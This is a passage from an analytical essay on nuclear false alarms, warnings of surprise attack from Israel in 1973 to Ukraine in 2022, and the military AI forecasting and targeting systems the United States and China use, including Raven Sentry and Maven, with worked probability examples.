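| 2:58 | Strategic Air Command ends its alert |

At one point a screen showed 220 missiles that had already landed. The officers told Senate investigators that they recognized the data as false within minutes. The sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and different command posts had different numbers. Yet the alert lasted 33 minutes, longer than a Soviet land-based missile would have taken to arrive. Hart and Goldwater were told that the duty officer called the second conference to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. *Nuclear weapons,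 AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* finds this explanation too generous, since he could have ended the incident much earlier.

Three days later NORAD ran its equipment in the same configuration to find the fault. The false missiles reappeared, and Strategic Air Command again sent its crews to start their engines. It took 17 minutes to cancel the alert, even though NORAD had been trying to reproduce the error.

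Officers kept giving weight to a screen of random numbers while their own sensor data contradicted it. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* asks what they would have done with an assessment written by a sophisticated AI system. Calling NORAD might not have settled the matter if nobody there knew how the system had reached its conclusion.

Soviet diplomats asked about the alerts within two weeks. Reporters had already asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see an American alert on their own warning systems and set off a chain reaction. An unnamed official could not rule it out and said he hoped the Soviets had the same safeguards.

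### Petrov and the five missiles

Shortly after midnight in Moscow on September 26, 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported a missile launch from the United States, and several more a few minutes later. Real missiles would have arrived about half an hour after launch. Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge at the satellite command center, had his crew check the equipment and software, and they found no fault. But the satellite images did not show a launch, and he reported a false alarm.

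Petrov later explained that nobody starts a war with only five missiles. He also thought a sudden attack was unlikely, and he did not fully trust a system that had officially entered service only nine months earlier. The satellite had detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds when the sun, the satellite and the American missile fields were in line.

Petrov's evidence was weaker than NORAD's had been. The images came from the same satellites that had raised the alarm, and the Soviet Union had no forward radars to confirm the launches early. His other reasons were judgments about how the United States would behave. As Forden points out, a few hundred false launches would have looked much more like the attack Petrov had been trained to expect.

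Forden writes that Petrov refused to pass on the alert, but Podvig writes that the computer had already sent it up the chain, apparently as far as the General Staff, before Petrov gave his assessment. Podvig thinks that officers higher up would probably have recognized the error anyway, and that they could have obtained at most the preliminary command from the leadership. The popular claim that Petrov prevented a nuclear war is therefore doubtful, though his judgment was correct and he could not have known what his superiors would do. Neither account mentions any movement of Soviet forces or any American reaction. Six weeks later, some Soviet forces went on alert during Able Archer 83.

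### The Norwegian research rocket

The warning of January 25, 1995, came from a real rocket, which Norwegian and American scientists launched from an island off northern Norway to study the northern lights. It rose to about 1,500 kilometers and looked to Russian radar operators like a Trident missile from an American submarine. Wright (2015) explains in *Nuclear War and the Science Experiment of January 25, 1995* that the rocket's path suggested a plan to blind Russia's radars by exploding a warhead high in the atmosphere before a larger attack.

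Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice apparently never reached the radar operators. The Norwegian center had launched 606 earlier rockets, none as large. The Independent's *How Boris saved the Kremlin* reported that this one flew for 23 minutes and fell into the sea. The radar could track the rocket moving away from Russia, and Forden infers that Russia's satellites, which were watching the American missile fields, showed no other launches. Other countries learned of the alarm that afternoon, when a Russian news agency falsely reported that air defenses had shot the rocket down.

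The next day President Boris Yeltsin said that he had used his nuclear suitcase for the first time, to talk to his generals and track the rocket. *Yeltsin Used Hot Line to Track Path Of Missile*, in The Moscow Times, reports that he also suggested the West might have been testing Russia. Forden and Wright both write that Russia was preparing to launch a nuclear attack. Podvig doubts that Yeltsin used the suitcase on the day of the launch. No disinterested source has confirmed that he did, and some evidence suggests that officials demonstrated the device to him a day later. Podvig found no account of Russia issuing even the preliminary command.

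### When both sides are already on alert

In *Nuclear Alerts and Crisis Management* (1985), the Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan studied the American alerts of 1960, 1962 and 1973. He argues that a false alarm is more dangerous when both sides are already on alert, because officers who expect an attack need less evidence to believe one is happening, and the other side's precautions seem to confirm it.

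The worked model shows how large this effect could be. Suppose a warning screen is 100 times more likely to show an attack if one is under way than if none is. In calm times, when the chance of an attack might be 1 in 10,000, a warning should raise it only to about 1 percent. In a crisis, when the chance is already 5 percent, the same warning raises it to 84 percent. If the other side has also dispersed its missiles out of fear, and analysts mistake this for ordinary evidence of an attack, they will put the chance at 98 percent when it should be 86 percent.

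In May 1960 the American defense secretary ordered an alert from Paris, where a summit was collapsing over an American spy plane that the Soviets had shot down. He meant it as a quiet check of readiness, but the public soon heard about it. In the Cuban missile crisis two years later, the United States and the Soviet Union kept forces on alert for about a month. Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010) repeats a story from Sagan's book *The Limits of Safety*. When the 1962 alert began, an Atlas missile at a California base was ready for a test flight. The air force put nuclear warheads on other missiles there and launched the Atlas on schedule. A Soviet observer who knew about the warheads could have mistaken the test for the start of an attack.

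The alert of October 1973 began with a forecast that the Soviet Union might send troops to the Middle East during the Arab-Israeli war. Brezhnev had written to President Nixon that it might do so alone if the United States would not act with it. Early on October 25, Henry Kissinger and Defense Secretary James Schlesinger put American forces worldwide on DEFCON 3, the middle of five readiness levels, to deter a Soviet intervention. On Guam, crews loaded nuclear weapons onto B-52 bombers, according to Smithsonian Magazine. The White House could not keep the alert secret. The Soviets sent no troops, either because the alert deterred them or because they had never firmly intended to. Russia Matters' *Brezhnev and Nixon* describes later research that attributes Soviet behavior to bad crisis management rather than an attempt to undermine American influence. If NORAD's screens had shown 1,400 missiles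 that night, officers could have explained them by the threat Brezhnev had made only hours earlier.

Sagan also worried that a false alarm might coincide with a real Soviet missile test. This nearly happened in 1980. Eleven weeks before the chip failed, Soviet submarines fired four missiles from near the Kuril Islands during training. One seemed able to reach an area that included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Strategic Air Command changed its readiness, and the president's airborne command post began to taxi, according to a White House memorandum published by the National Security Archive. The conference call ended after five minutes, when officers established that the missiles were coming down on Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East.

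### Did the checks work, or were the times calm enough?

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not come close to nuclear war in June 1980, because people had correctly evaluated the computer's errors. Brown said much the same about the 1979 false warning. PONARS Eurasia's *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch* recounts that after the 1995 alarm, Russia's military also insisted that its system had worked properly.

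Podvig gives further examples of Soviet officers ignoring bad information. In the mid-1970s a malfunction sent about thirty missile command centers an order to go on combat alert, and only one obeyed. In 1978 the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran a training program to impress a visiting party official. The program sent a warning of a Chinese missile attack to the General Staff, and officers canceled the warning seven minutes before the supposed impact.

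Others have found the record less comforting. GAO, the auditing agency of the US Congress, testified in 1985 that the false warnings had brought American forces "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Sagan thought officials blamed cheap chips and wrong tapes to avoid admitting that they had designed parts of the system badly. He called the difficulty of interpreting such events "the catch 22 of close calls", because an error that people catch can be taken as proof of either safety or danger.

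According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, low tension made officers skeptical of the 1979 warning from the start. That explanation fits some later cases less well, because the Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan by June 1980 and U.S.-Soviet relations were even worse in September 1983. But there was no confrontation in either month that made officers expect war within days. Petrov could still reason that an attack out of nowhere was unlikely, which he could hardly have done during the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962.

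That crisis also included at least one false warning. *The Limits of Safety* describes how radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile from Cuba heading for Florida on October 28, 1962, after a test tape and a passing satellite had confused them. NORAD learned the report was wrong when nothing exploded. So people did catch an error while both sides were on alert, although a single missile gave them less reason to act than 1,400 would have.

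The evidence supports the officials on the four warnings, especially the two American ones, where satellites and radars gave people good reason to distrust the screens. It gives much weaker support for trusting the same checks in a crisis. Few cases come from such times, and although no false alarm has led to nuclear war, researchers might not have survived to study one that did.

### A second sensor can check a missile but not an intention

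Satellites detect heat and radars detect solid objects, so a single fault is unlikely to cause false warnings from both. If each wrongly reports an attack on one in every 100 days without one, and their errors are independent, both will do so on the same day only once in 10,000 such days. Several screens showing the same message from NORAD don't provide this protection, because one faulty chip can corrupt the message on all of them.

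A working sensor that detects nothing also provides strong evidence against an attack. Suppose the satellites would miss a mass attack only once in 1,000 times. If they detected nothing, the mistaken 98 percent estimate would fall to about 5 percent.

No sensor can check a forecast that a rival will attack next week. A second satellite may confirm that the rival's launchers have moved, but both sides already agree that they moved and disagree about why. A second forecasting system might help, but it may repeat the same mistake if it uses the same intelligence reports. A week without an attack would not prove the forecast wrong either.

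A precise probability can make a bad warning look more reliable than it is, even when there is something physical to check. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Moon and Nuclear War* (2015) describes how, in October 1960, a radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and reported a massive Soviet attack with 99.9 percent certainty. When a forecast of a rival's plans is wrong, there may be no physical source of the error for engineers to find.

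*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) argues that AI may detect launches well but lack the political and military context needed to judge whether a launch is a threat. In the case of the Norwegian rocket, the radar correctly detected a launch, but the operators mistook its purpose. Norway's notice could have corrected them, and Norway later changed its notification procedures. However, Russia had little reason to think Norway was lying about a research flight, whereas a rival that announces an exercise during a crisis is much harder to believe.

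## Forecasts that did not fulfil themselves in Israel, Afghanistan and Ukraine

A rival's exercise can also be cover for a real attack, as Israel found in October 1973. When Egypt and Syria massed their armies on its borders, Israeli leaders thought they were probably watching a large exercise. That spring, Israel had prepared for an Egyptian attack that did not come, and historians still disagree about why.

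### Israel's alert in the spring of 1973

Egypt wanted to recover the Sinai peninsula, which Israel had captured in 1967. In April 1973 Israel received reports that Egypt would attack in mid-May. Defense Minister Moshe Dayan and Chief of Staff David Elazar began an expensive redeployment of the army, code-named Blue-White. Eli Zeira, who had run military intelligence for six months, did not expect war, and Egypt did not attack in May.

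In the usual Israeli account, Egypt and Syria were about to attack, and Israel deterred them by preparing for war and calling up some of its reservists. If so, the forecast of war helped prevent the attack it predicted. *The Collapse of the Israeli Intelligence's Conception* (2013) uses Egyptian memoirs and the minutes of Israeli meetings to dispute nearly all of this. It argues that no attack was near, that Israel's leaders did not think one was, and that the steps they took could only have mattered months later. It also says that the army called up the reservists for the Independence Day parade in Jerusalem.

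On this account, the Israelis had worried for another reason, the arrival of Libyan Mirage jets and Iraqi Hunters in Egypt in April. Israeli analysts had assumed that Egypt would not fight until it could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. The aircraft seemed to meet the first condition. Israel shared its analysis with the White House and the CIA and updated its war plans, and the government told the army to be ready for war at the end of the summer. War began on October 6, so the spring forecast was roughly right, which makes it puzzling that the army ignored the order when the time came.

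The quiet in May can therefore be read as a prevented attack, a false alarm or an early warning of the October attack. The political scientist Michael Handel thought such doubt was inherent in warning. In *The Yom Kippur War and the Inevitability of Surprise*, Handel (1977) summed up his pessimism about preventing surprise attacks in five paradoxes. One of them, the self-negating prophecy, is another name for the self-defeating forecast, a warning that looks wrong afterward because it worked.

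Suppose there was a 30 percent chance that Egypt planned to attack in May, and an Israeli alert would have stopped half of such attacks. If May passed without war, Bayes' rule would lower the estimated chance that Egypt had planned an attack from 30 to about 18 percent. Someone who ignores the possibility that the alert prevented an attack will lower the estimate to zero and trust the next warning too little.

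Handel advised armies to depend less on warning and to plan their deployment and mobilization on the assumption that they would get none.

### The October attack

Betts describes how the absence of war in May damaged Elazar's credibility, while Zeira seemed to have been right. In October Zeira again thought war unlikely, and according to The Forward's *In the Trenches Panic and Disillusionment*, he kept to his estimate of "low probability" even after aerial photographs showed a massive Egyptian deployment. On the other front, Syria had eight times as many tanks as Israel.

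Dayan and Elazar were uneasy but accepted the estimate, partly because they counted on secret taps on Arab communication lines to warn them in time. Intelligence officers were not supposed to activate the taps too early, since using them risked discovery, but the taps could not provide any warning while they were off.

Egypt and Syria also knew what Israeli analysts were looking for. The Algemeiner's *Golda Meir* (2020), an opinion article, cites an Israeli army investigation which found that the two countries had supplied plenty of false information about how much they feared Israel. The analysts took this fear as a sign that they would not attack. But a state planning a surprise attack also has good reason to look afraid, so the reports should hardly have changed the analysts' estimate of the risk of war. Their error was the opposite of the one in the worked model, where A mistook a frightened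 state for an aggressive one.

Other warnings reached Israel. King Hussein of Jordan met Prime Minister Golda Meir before the war, and early Israeli newspaper accounts claimed he told her plainly that Syria and Egypt were about to attack, though Brookings' *Enigma* notes that people still dispute what he said. By October 5, five of the six senior military intelligence analysts who followed Egypt and Syria thought war was certain or highly likely. Israel's leaders did not know this because they received a single estimate that hid the disagreement. INSS (2025), an Israeli research institute, counts 1973 among the cases in which analysts misread reliable warning.

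On October 5, Elazar acted on his unease by putting the regular army on high alert and reinforcing the front line, according to Even (2019) in *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War*. But most of Israel's strength was in its reserves, and the leaders hesitated to call them all up, partly because they feared that a full mobilization would cause escalation. When they met in Tel Aviv at 8:05 the next morning, they expected an attack that day but were still debating how many reservists to call. Israel State Archives' *War with Egypt and Syria breaks out* records that Meir had also told her diplomats to inform Washington, perhaps in time to avoid the war.

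Meir decided not to strike first. Jewish Virtual Library's *The Yom Kippur War* explains that a first strike would have improved Israel's chances and reduced its casualties, but she feared Israel would lose American support. She put the probability of an attack close to 100 percent, far above the thresholds in the worked model. But if Israel would have lost its main supplier by striking first, doing so could look worse than waiting, however likely an attack was.

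Zeira's forecast was probably the more dangerous one in 1973. A forecast of peace can be self-defeating because a defender who believes it may keep few troops at the border, which makes an attack more attractive. Egypt and Syria had decided on war for their own reasons, but they worked to keep Israel believing that forecast.

### Raven Sentry in Afghanistan

American analysts in Afghanistan had thousands of attacks to learn from, while Israel's analysts had only a few wars. In 2019 the Americans began using data on these attacks to train an AI system called Raven Sentry. The United States was withdrawing troops, which left fewer people on the ground to collect intelligence. Colonel Thomas Spahr described the project in a 2024 article in *Parameters*, the journal of the US Army War College.

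The system compared records of past insurgent attacks with mostly unclassified information about the conditions around each attack, including the weather, the calendar, and activity near mosques, religious schools and places where insurgents had gathered before. When similar conditions recurred, it warned that an attack was likely. Insurgents often repeated themselves, so the system did not need information about what any Taliban commander was thinking.

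By October 2020 Raven Sentry's accuracy had reached 70 percent, according to The Decoder's *AI warning system Raven Sentry*. Human analysts did about as well, but Spahr said the software was much faster and was still improving when it shut down in 2021.

Such a system is hard to score because troops may respond to a warning and stop the attack. Suppose the software gives 100 warnings and attacks follow 70 of them. Troops act on 40 warnings, and attacks follow 20 of those. They do nothing about the other 60, and attacks follow 50.

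| How to score the warnings that troops acted on | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Count a warning as correct only if an attack followed | 70% |
| Leave out the warnings that troops acted on | 83% |
| Count every quiet outcome after troops acted as an attack prevented | 90% |

The strictest rule penalizes the software whenever it helps, and the most generous one counts its false alarms as successes. Leaving out the 40 warnings is fairest if troops responded more or less at random, but it makes the software look worse than it is if they responded to the most convincing ones. A commander could settle the matter by deliberately ignoring some warnings, but few would risk lives to do so. In practice, the best evidence would come from days when no troops were available to respond. Readers cannot tell from an accuracy figure alone which rule was used.

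Raven Sentry avoided part of this problem because analysts did not treat its warnings as infallible and used them to decide where to point spy satellites and which communications to intercept. Insurgents could not see a satellite change its target, so using a forecast this way could improve the next estimate without affecting whether they attacked.

There was also little risk of a spiral, because the Taliban were already at war and did not need to feel threatened to attack a district center. If they found it well guarded, they could wait or attack somewhere else. The system's record is good evidence that software can learn the habits of an enemy that attacks often, but much weaker evidence that it can forecast a war between two states that have been at peace.

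### The forecast of Russia's invasion of Ukraine

The United States forecast Russia's February 2022 invasion of Ukraine months ahead without such algorithms, though The Decoder also quotes the view that they would have made a great difference. The United States had far more trouble persuading others to act than predicting the invasion.

In the spring of 2021, Russia moved large forces to the Ukrainian border. American intelligence suggested that President Vladimir Putin might use a speech on April 21 to make the case for military action. President Joe Biden called Putin and offered a summit. The speech was milder than expected, and the next day the Russian army announced that its exercises were over. Taipei Times' *The Phone Call* (2026) says the offer seemed to have worked, although Putin had probably already decided against diplomacy. The Intercept (2022) reports that Russia left some troops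 and equipment near the border, which made it easier to mobilize quickly later. As with Israel's quiet May, the calm looked like successful deterrence but may have been only a pause.

Russian forces built up again in September. *Out of the Shadows* (Jones, 2026), a US Army War College study, describes a mid-October briefing at which Biden's advisers showed him satellite images, intercepted messages and reports from human sources. The advisers expected a winter attack on several fronts, in which Russia would take Kyiv within days and remove President Volodymyr Zelensky.

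Some of the intercepted military messages described actions that made little sense without an invasion, though none mentioned one. Analysts also saw Russia expanding its reserves and, later, planning a new political order for Ukraine. These signs were much better evidence than the full parking lots the KGB had looked for, because a state that was only bluffing would have had little reason to produce them.

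By December 2021 Washington had a fairly clear picture of Russia's plan to invade Ukraine but no solid evidence that Putin had decided to carry it out. Some CIA analysts later thought he had decided in the first half of 2020, while The Intercept reported in March 2022 that American intelligence believed he had decided at the last minute. Both could be true if he settled on the aim early and gave the final order late.

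Biden sent William Burns, the CIA director, to Moscow in November to warn that an invasion of Ukraine would have severe consequences. Putin, by telephone from the Black Sea coast, complained that an American warship had missiles that could reach him within minutes. Burns came home convinced that Putin would attack. Biden then took the unusual step of publishing some of the intelligence.

| Date | What American officials disclosed |
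|---|---|
| December 3 | A plan to attack on several fronts in early 2022, with up to 175,000 troops |
| January 14 | Operatives in place to stage a fake attack on Russians or Russian speakers |
| January 20 | Russian efforts to recruit Ukrainian officials for an occupation government |
| January 28 | Field hospitals and blood supplies near the border |
| February 3 | A plan for a fake video of Ukrainian atrocities, with actors as mourners |
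| February 11 | An invasion possible "any day now" |

Russia denied that it planned to invade. Putin told Biden that the troops were there because NATO was expanding, and in February Russia announced that units were going home while American officials counted perhaps 7,000 more troops arriving. Some of the people issuing denials may have believed them. According to the Taipei Times, Putin kept the plan from his foreign minister, his spokesman and Dmitry Kozak, who handled talks with Ukraine. Kozak often spoke to Zelensky's chief of staff, Andriy Yermak, and probably reassured him sincerely. The spiral model recommends talking to the other side, but here that would have produced sincere assurances from people who didn't know Putin's plan.

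### Rhombus Power's 80 percent

Rhombus Power, a Silicon Valley contractor, says it used generative AI to predict Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine four months ahead with 80 percent certainty, for a US government client (Fortune, 2024). Gradient Consulting's *How America built an AI tool to predict Taliban attacks* credits Rhombus with building Raven Sentry, but Gradient works for Rhombus and is not a neutral source.

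Rhombus's founder, Anshu Roy, described the method in The National's *Did AI predict the Wagner rebellion* (2023). The company's platform, Guardian, detected unusual activity at several strategic places in late 2021. It then analysed who was there and what they were buying, including local business transactions near Russian bases. Roy said people were doing what one does when "preparing for the long haul".

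This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Neither article reproduces the forecast or lists the company's other forecasts. An 80 percent estimate followed by an invasion is only one success. Software that gave 80 percent after every large build-up would also have succeeded in February 2022, but it would have failed in April 2021. *Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025) calls the predictions only "reportedly accurate". It found no AI system at the time that could reliably predict such crises.

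Even if the forecast was exactly as described, there is no public evidence that it changed a decision. It came in late October, after Biden's advisers had briefed him on the same danger.

General Stanley McChrystal, who advises Rhombus, told The National that when the indicators are clear, leaders "can't pretend that it's not likely to happen". Yet leaders in Paris, Berlin and Kyiv pretended for months that a Russian invasion of Ukraine was unlikely.

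### Why Europe doubted the forecast

Étienne de Poncins, France's ambassador in Kyiv, said his government had the same information about the troops but differed about what Putin was thinking. A British official thought the French and Germans had started by asking why Putin would invade, while the British asked why he wouldn't.

European analysts had good reason to doubt that Russia would invade. According to Russian estimates that a Western intelligence service had obtained, Moscow expected only 10 percent of Ukrainians to resist. Even that was about four million people, far too many for the force on the border to control. The analysts concluded that an invasion would fail and that Putin, whom they thought largely rational, would not try it. They were right that the plan was bad, but they wrongly assumed that Putin could see this too. He had kept the plan from most of the people who might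 have told him.

They also remembered 2003, when the United States used faulty intelligence to justify invading Iraq. American officials now shared a great deal of intelligence but often concealed its sources, so allies had to take some of it on trust. When Avril Haines, the director of national intelligence, briefed NATO in November, some officials feared that a strong response might provoke the invasion she was predicting.

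Jones describes a sensible compromise in which the allies, after a month of briefings, agreed to start planning for a Russian invasion while still disagreeing about whether it would happen. Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, objects to sorting warnings into successes and failures, and the warning about Ukraine fits neither label well. It convinced Washington, London and the Baltic states early and Poland in the last two weeks, but France and Germany still rejected the idea of a full-scale attack on Kyiv the night before it came.

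### Did disclosure change what Russia did?

Antony Blinken, the American secretary of state, was convinced that the United States had delayed the invasion by exposing Putin's plans. On February 10 intelligence agencies expected an attack around February 16 or 17, and it came on February 24. The later date is consistent with a real delay, but also with an estimate that was a week off.

Disclosure may have made some of Russia's pretexts less convincing, since a fake video persuades fewer people if they have already heard about it. But Russia kept inventing them, blaming Ukraine for a car bombing in the Donbas region and claiming that Ukrainians were staging a radioactive incident. The publicity probably had more effect on Western governments, which were better prepared to respond together when the war began. It did not deter the invasion, and NATO's secretary-general, Jens Stoltenberg, later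 admitted that the alliance's efforts as a whole had failed to do so.

The forecast also probably did not provoke the invasion. Biden's advisers laid out the Russian plan before Burns went to Moscow and seven weeks before the first public disclosure, so neither event could have caused the planning. The West might still have influenced Putin's final order, but it gave him little new reason to fear an attack. In early February Biden sent about 2,000 troops to Germany and Poland and moved another 1,000 to Romania, and he made clear that American forces would not fight in Ukraine. This restraint also made the West's threat less frightening to a leader who wanted to invade. Putin expected Europe to be divided over sanctions and had built up reserves to withstand them.

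Another American forecast came closer to fulfilling itself. American and British analysts expected Russia to take Kyiv quickly, partly because they relied too much on the Russian army's flattering reports about itself. When Ukraine's defense minister, Oleksiy Reznikov, asked the Pentagon in November for more and better weapons, it refused. He compared Ukraine to a neighbor with three days to live, who gets pity but no expensive medicine. Withholding weapons because Ukraine was expected to lose made it more likely to lose. Ukraine survived anyway, so the forecast was wrong.

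### What holding back cost Ukraine

Zelensky mainly feared a self-fulfilling forecast, much like the one that caused the run on Merton's bank. If the government told people that war was coming, they might withdraw their savings and leave, and the country could collapse without Russia sending in a soldier. He suspected this was Putin's real plan. In January he told Ukrainians in a video not to rush out for food and matches, and said they would be grilling meat as usual that summer.

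He also worried that a general mobilization would let Putin claim that Ukraine was preparing to attack. A Ukrainian official quoted in Arab News' *US intelligence predicted Russia's invasion plans* gave the same two reasons, and said that Kyiv had privately been convinced for about two weeks that Russia would invade. But the Taipei Times' sources say the president did not believe it until the very end, and the official had an obvious interest in making the government look less surprised.

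The army's commander, Valerii Zaluzhnyi, wanted martial law so that he could legally move troops into position. On February 22, two days before the invasion, Ukraine's security council refused and declared a state of emergency instead. Zaluzhnyi's generals had rehearsed their response to a Russian attack on Kyiv on paper, but they could not prepare for it openly. On the evening before the invasion, they mined the sea near Odesa and moved some units without permission, knowing they might face trial if no war came. A few military intelligence officers had been renting safe houses since January under the guise of a training exercise.

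Zaluzhnyi says the delay did Ukraine serious harm. Its forces only narrowly won the early battle for Hostomel airfield, which Russia needed for its assault on Kyiv. Many thousands of civilians who had followed the advice to stay calm came under fire or Russian occupation. Mark Warner, who chaired the US Senate's intelligence committee, thought that an earlier mobilization would not have stopped the invasion but might have allowed "a bit of a better fight".

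A general in Ukrainian military intelligence disagrees. He thinks that if Zelensky had raised the alarm, millions would have fled and the country would probably have fallen. Nobody can test this, but it is a much better argument against a televised warning than against moving brigades toward Kyiv. Large troop movements would have been hard to hide, though, so Zelensky could not easily have moved the brigades without alarming the public. The worry about giving Putin a pretext looks weaker in hindsight, since he was fabricating pretexts anyway.

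### What decides whether a forecast provokes or prevents an attack

An alert can provoke an attack only if the adversary might attack out of fear. Egypt in 1973 wanted its territory back, and Russia in 2022 wanted control of Ukraine, so restraint by Israel or Ukraine gave them little reason to hold back. Russia's lists of Ukrainians to arrest or kill after the invasion were better evidence of its motives than Putin's complaint about the American warship, because a state worried only about its own safety would not need such lists. But the motives were harder to see at the time, and someone who took the complaint at face value might reasonably have advised Ukraine to do nothing alarming.

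To prevent an attack, the defender's response has to make the attack look less likely to succeed, and the attacker has to notice it in time. In Ukraine's case, Washington believed the forecast but had ruled out sending troops. Kyiv could have mobilized, but it did not believe the forecast and did not do so.

A hypothetical example illustrates Kyiv's choice. Suppose an ambitious adversary attacks 90 percent of the time if Ukraine does nothing and 60 percent of the time if it mobilizes. For a frightened adversary, the figures are 10 percent and 40 percent. An attack does 100 units of damage if Ukraine is unprepared and 70 if it is ready. Mobilizing is then the better choice if there is more than a 27 percent chance that the adversary is ambitious. Ukraine does not have to be confident that Russia is ambitious, because mobilizing also limits the damage if Russia attacks anyway.

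But if mobilizing causes 20 units of damage through panic and flight, the threshold rises to 58 percent. Much of the disagreement between Zaluzhnyi and Zelensky is about the size of that damage, which American satellites and intercepts could not measure. Ukrainians still disagree about it, though they were arguably better placed to estimate it than anyone in Washington.

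## The forecasting systems that the United States and China use now

General Glen VanHerck led NORAD and US Northern Command, which defend North America. In July 2021, his staff had just finished testing software meant to give advance warning of events such as troop build-ups. Three months earlier, Russia had massed troops near Ukraine and then declared its exercises over. VanHerck told Breaking Defense that if software had given Washington three more days' notice of that build-up, diplomats and allies could have used the time to negotiate or move forces.

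American and Chinese organizations have, or say they have, several systems that could form part of the loop. Most find and sort objects such as ships, aircraft and trucks. Few are said to forecast government decisions.

| System | Status | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Global Information Dominance Experiments | Tested in 2021, first capabilities fielded from late 2023 | Spot unusual activity and offer commanders options |
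| Maven Smart System | Deployed | Finds and sorts objects, suggests targets |
| "Strategic friction" tool | Built by 2021, current use unclear | Predicts Chinese reactions to American actions |
| Thunderforge | Prototype, due for use in a 2025 exercise | Helps write war plans and tests them in simulations |
| Agent Network and Project Grant | Begun in 2026 | Planning and deterrence |
| StarSee | Developed, extent of use unclear | Combines intelligence for Chinese commanders |
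| MizarVision and Jing'an | Advertised | Track American ships and aircraft |

### Days of warning

VanHerck was testing the software as part of the Global Information Dominance Experiments. All eleven US combatant commands, the headquarters that direct American forces in each region or specialty, took part in the third experiment. The Watch (2021) reports that real military units responded to simulated threats. The first stage was meant to find affordable ways to deliver rapid indications and warnings, and later stages tested software that suggested options for deterring or defending against an adversary.

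VanHerck explained the warning software to reporters later that month, in a briefing transcribed as *NORTHCOM Commander Gen. Glen D. VanHerck Conducts Press Briefing* (2021). The software learns how many cars are usually in a particular parking lot. When the number changes enough, the software sends an alert, and analysts point a satellite at the site for a closer look. He said the data already existed, but analysts had sometimes taken days to get through them. Faster processing, he said, would give him days of warning instead of minutes or hours, leaving time to position forces or send the adversary a message.

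KGB officers also watched parking lots in the 1980s, but Moscow rarely learned how many cars were normal. Software that has counted cars in the same lot for a year has that baseline, so its alerts are better evidence. They might still be frequent. If the software watched 1,000 sites and each set off an alert on 1 percent of ordinary days, analysts would have about ten alerts to check every day. An average taken in calm months also becomes a poor guide once the adversary has seen American forces move, as happened with A's software in the worked model.

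A reporter at the briefing asked about a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which people who already worried about an adversary's intentions would read the new information in that light. VanHerck answered that he expected "exactly the opposite". He said that commanders who get information late can only react to what a competitor has done, and may have to escalate, while early information lets them pick up the phone or position forces as a deterrent. He added that people would still make all the decisions.

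He was right that time helps. In the worked model, it was enough for one side to pause and check. But of the two uses he gave for the extra time, a phone call may calm the other side, while positioning forces gives it a new reason to worry, possibly before it has decided anything. Leaving the decision to people does not remove this problem, since people made every decision in 1914 and 1967. Washington also would not have learned why the Russian troops were moving in the spring of 2021 just by having three more days' notice.

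VanHerck said that the armed forces could field the software "tomorrow". But he also warned that his two commands did not have enough AI, according to FedScoop's *Northern Command*. The eighth experiment, in December 2023, ended with the Pentagon fielding the first parts of a network meant to connect commanders around the world, according to ExecutiveGov (2023). Republic World (2025) reports that more than a year later, trouble combining data still prevented full use of the network, so the Pentagon began a series of smaller experiments to solve the problem.

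### Maven and the war with Iran

The Pentagon uses the Maven Smart System far more widely. It grew out of Project Maven, which began in 2017 as an attempt to have software search drone video for objects, because analysts could not keep up with the footage. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), an interview about Manson's book on the project, describes the resulting system as a digital map, built by the software company Palantir, that combines about 179 data feeds, including drone video and intercepted signals. An officer can click on a dot on the map and use its coordinates to order a strike.

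The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. In the first 24 hours, they hit more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). The United States hit 13,000 targets in 38 days. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that the number of people using Maven grew from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 in September.

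According to Kane and Chaudhry's *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026), Central Command, which ran the American side of the war, also used Anthropic's language model Claude through Maven. Manson says that the language models sped up the steps between finding a target and deciding what to do about it, but did not find the targets themselves. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* reports that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools in Maven by August, after a dispute over the limits the company wanted to put on military use.

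Maven did not have to forecast intentions to do any of this, so the war is strong evidence that the United States can use AI to find things quickly, but almost no evidence about whether AI can predict a rival's decisions. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that it is also unclear whether the more numerous and faster strikes that targeting systems allow bring victory. Almost nine months after the first attack, Iran was still striking American forces in the region.

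Fast targeting could still make a forecast more dangerous by raising what a rival expects to lose if it is struck first. In his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026), Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, told Congress that Maven and a companion data platform had compressed targeting timelines "from days into seconds" in the Iran war. A rival that keeps its missiles on trucks might conclude that dispersing them no longer protects them. But Iran kept attacking after 13,000 strikes, which suggests that a rival could still fight back after being struck first.

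Maven may come closer to forecasting. Stanley said in September 2026 that his department was working to add modeling and simulation, along with data on the readiness and location of American forces, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026). Manson suggests that AI might one day help the United States tell whether a Chinese exercise around Taiwan was cover for an invasion. That would be a forecast of intention, but such a system would be hard to train because it would have no invasion of the island to learn from.

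### Plans for deterrence and war planning

In a memo dated January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set out an AI strategy for the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The strategy created seven "pace-setting projects", each with a single leader and six months to give a first demonstration (Department of War, 2026). Two of them are directly relevant to forecasting.

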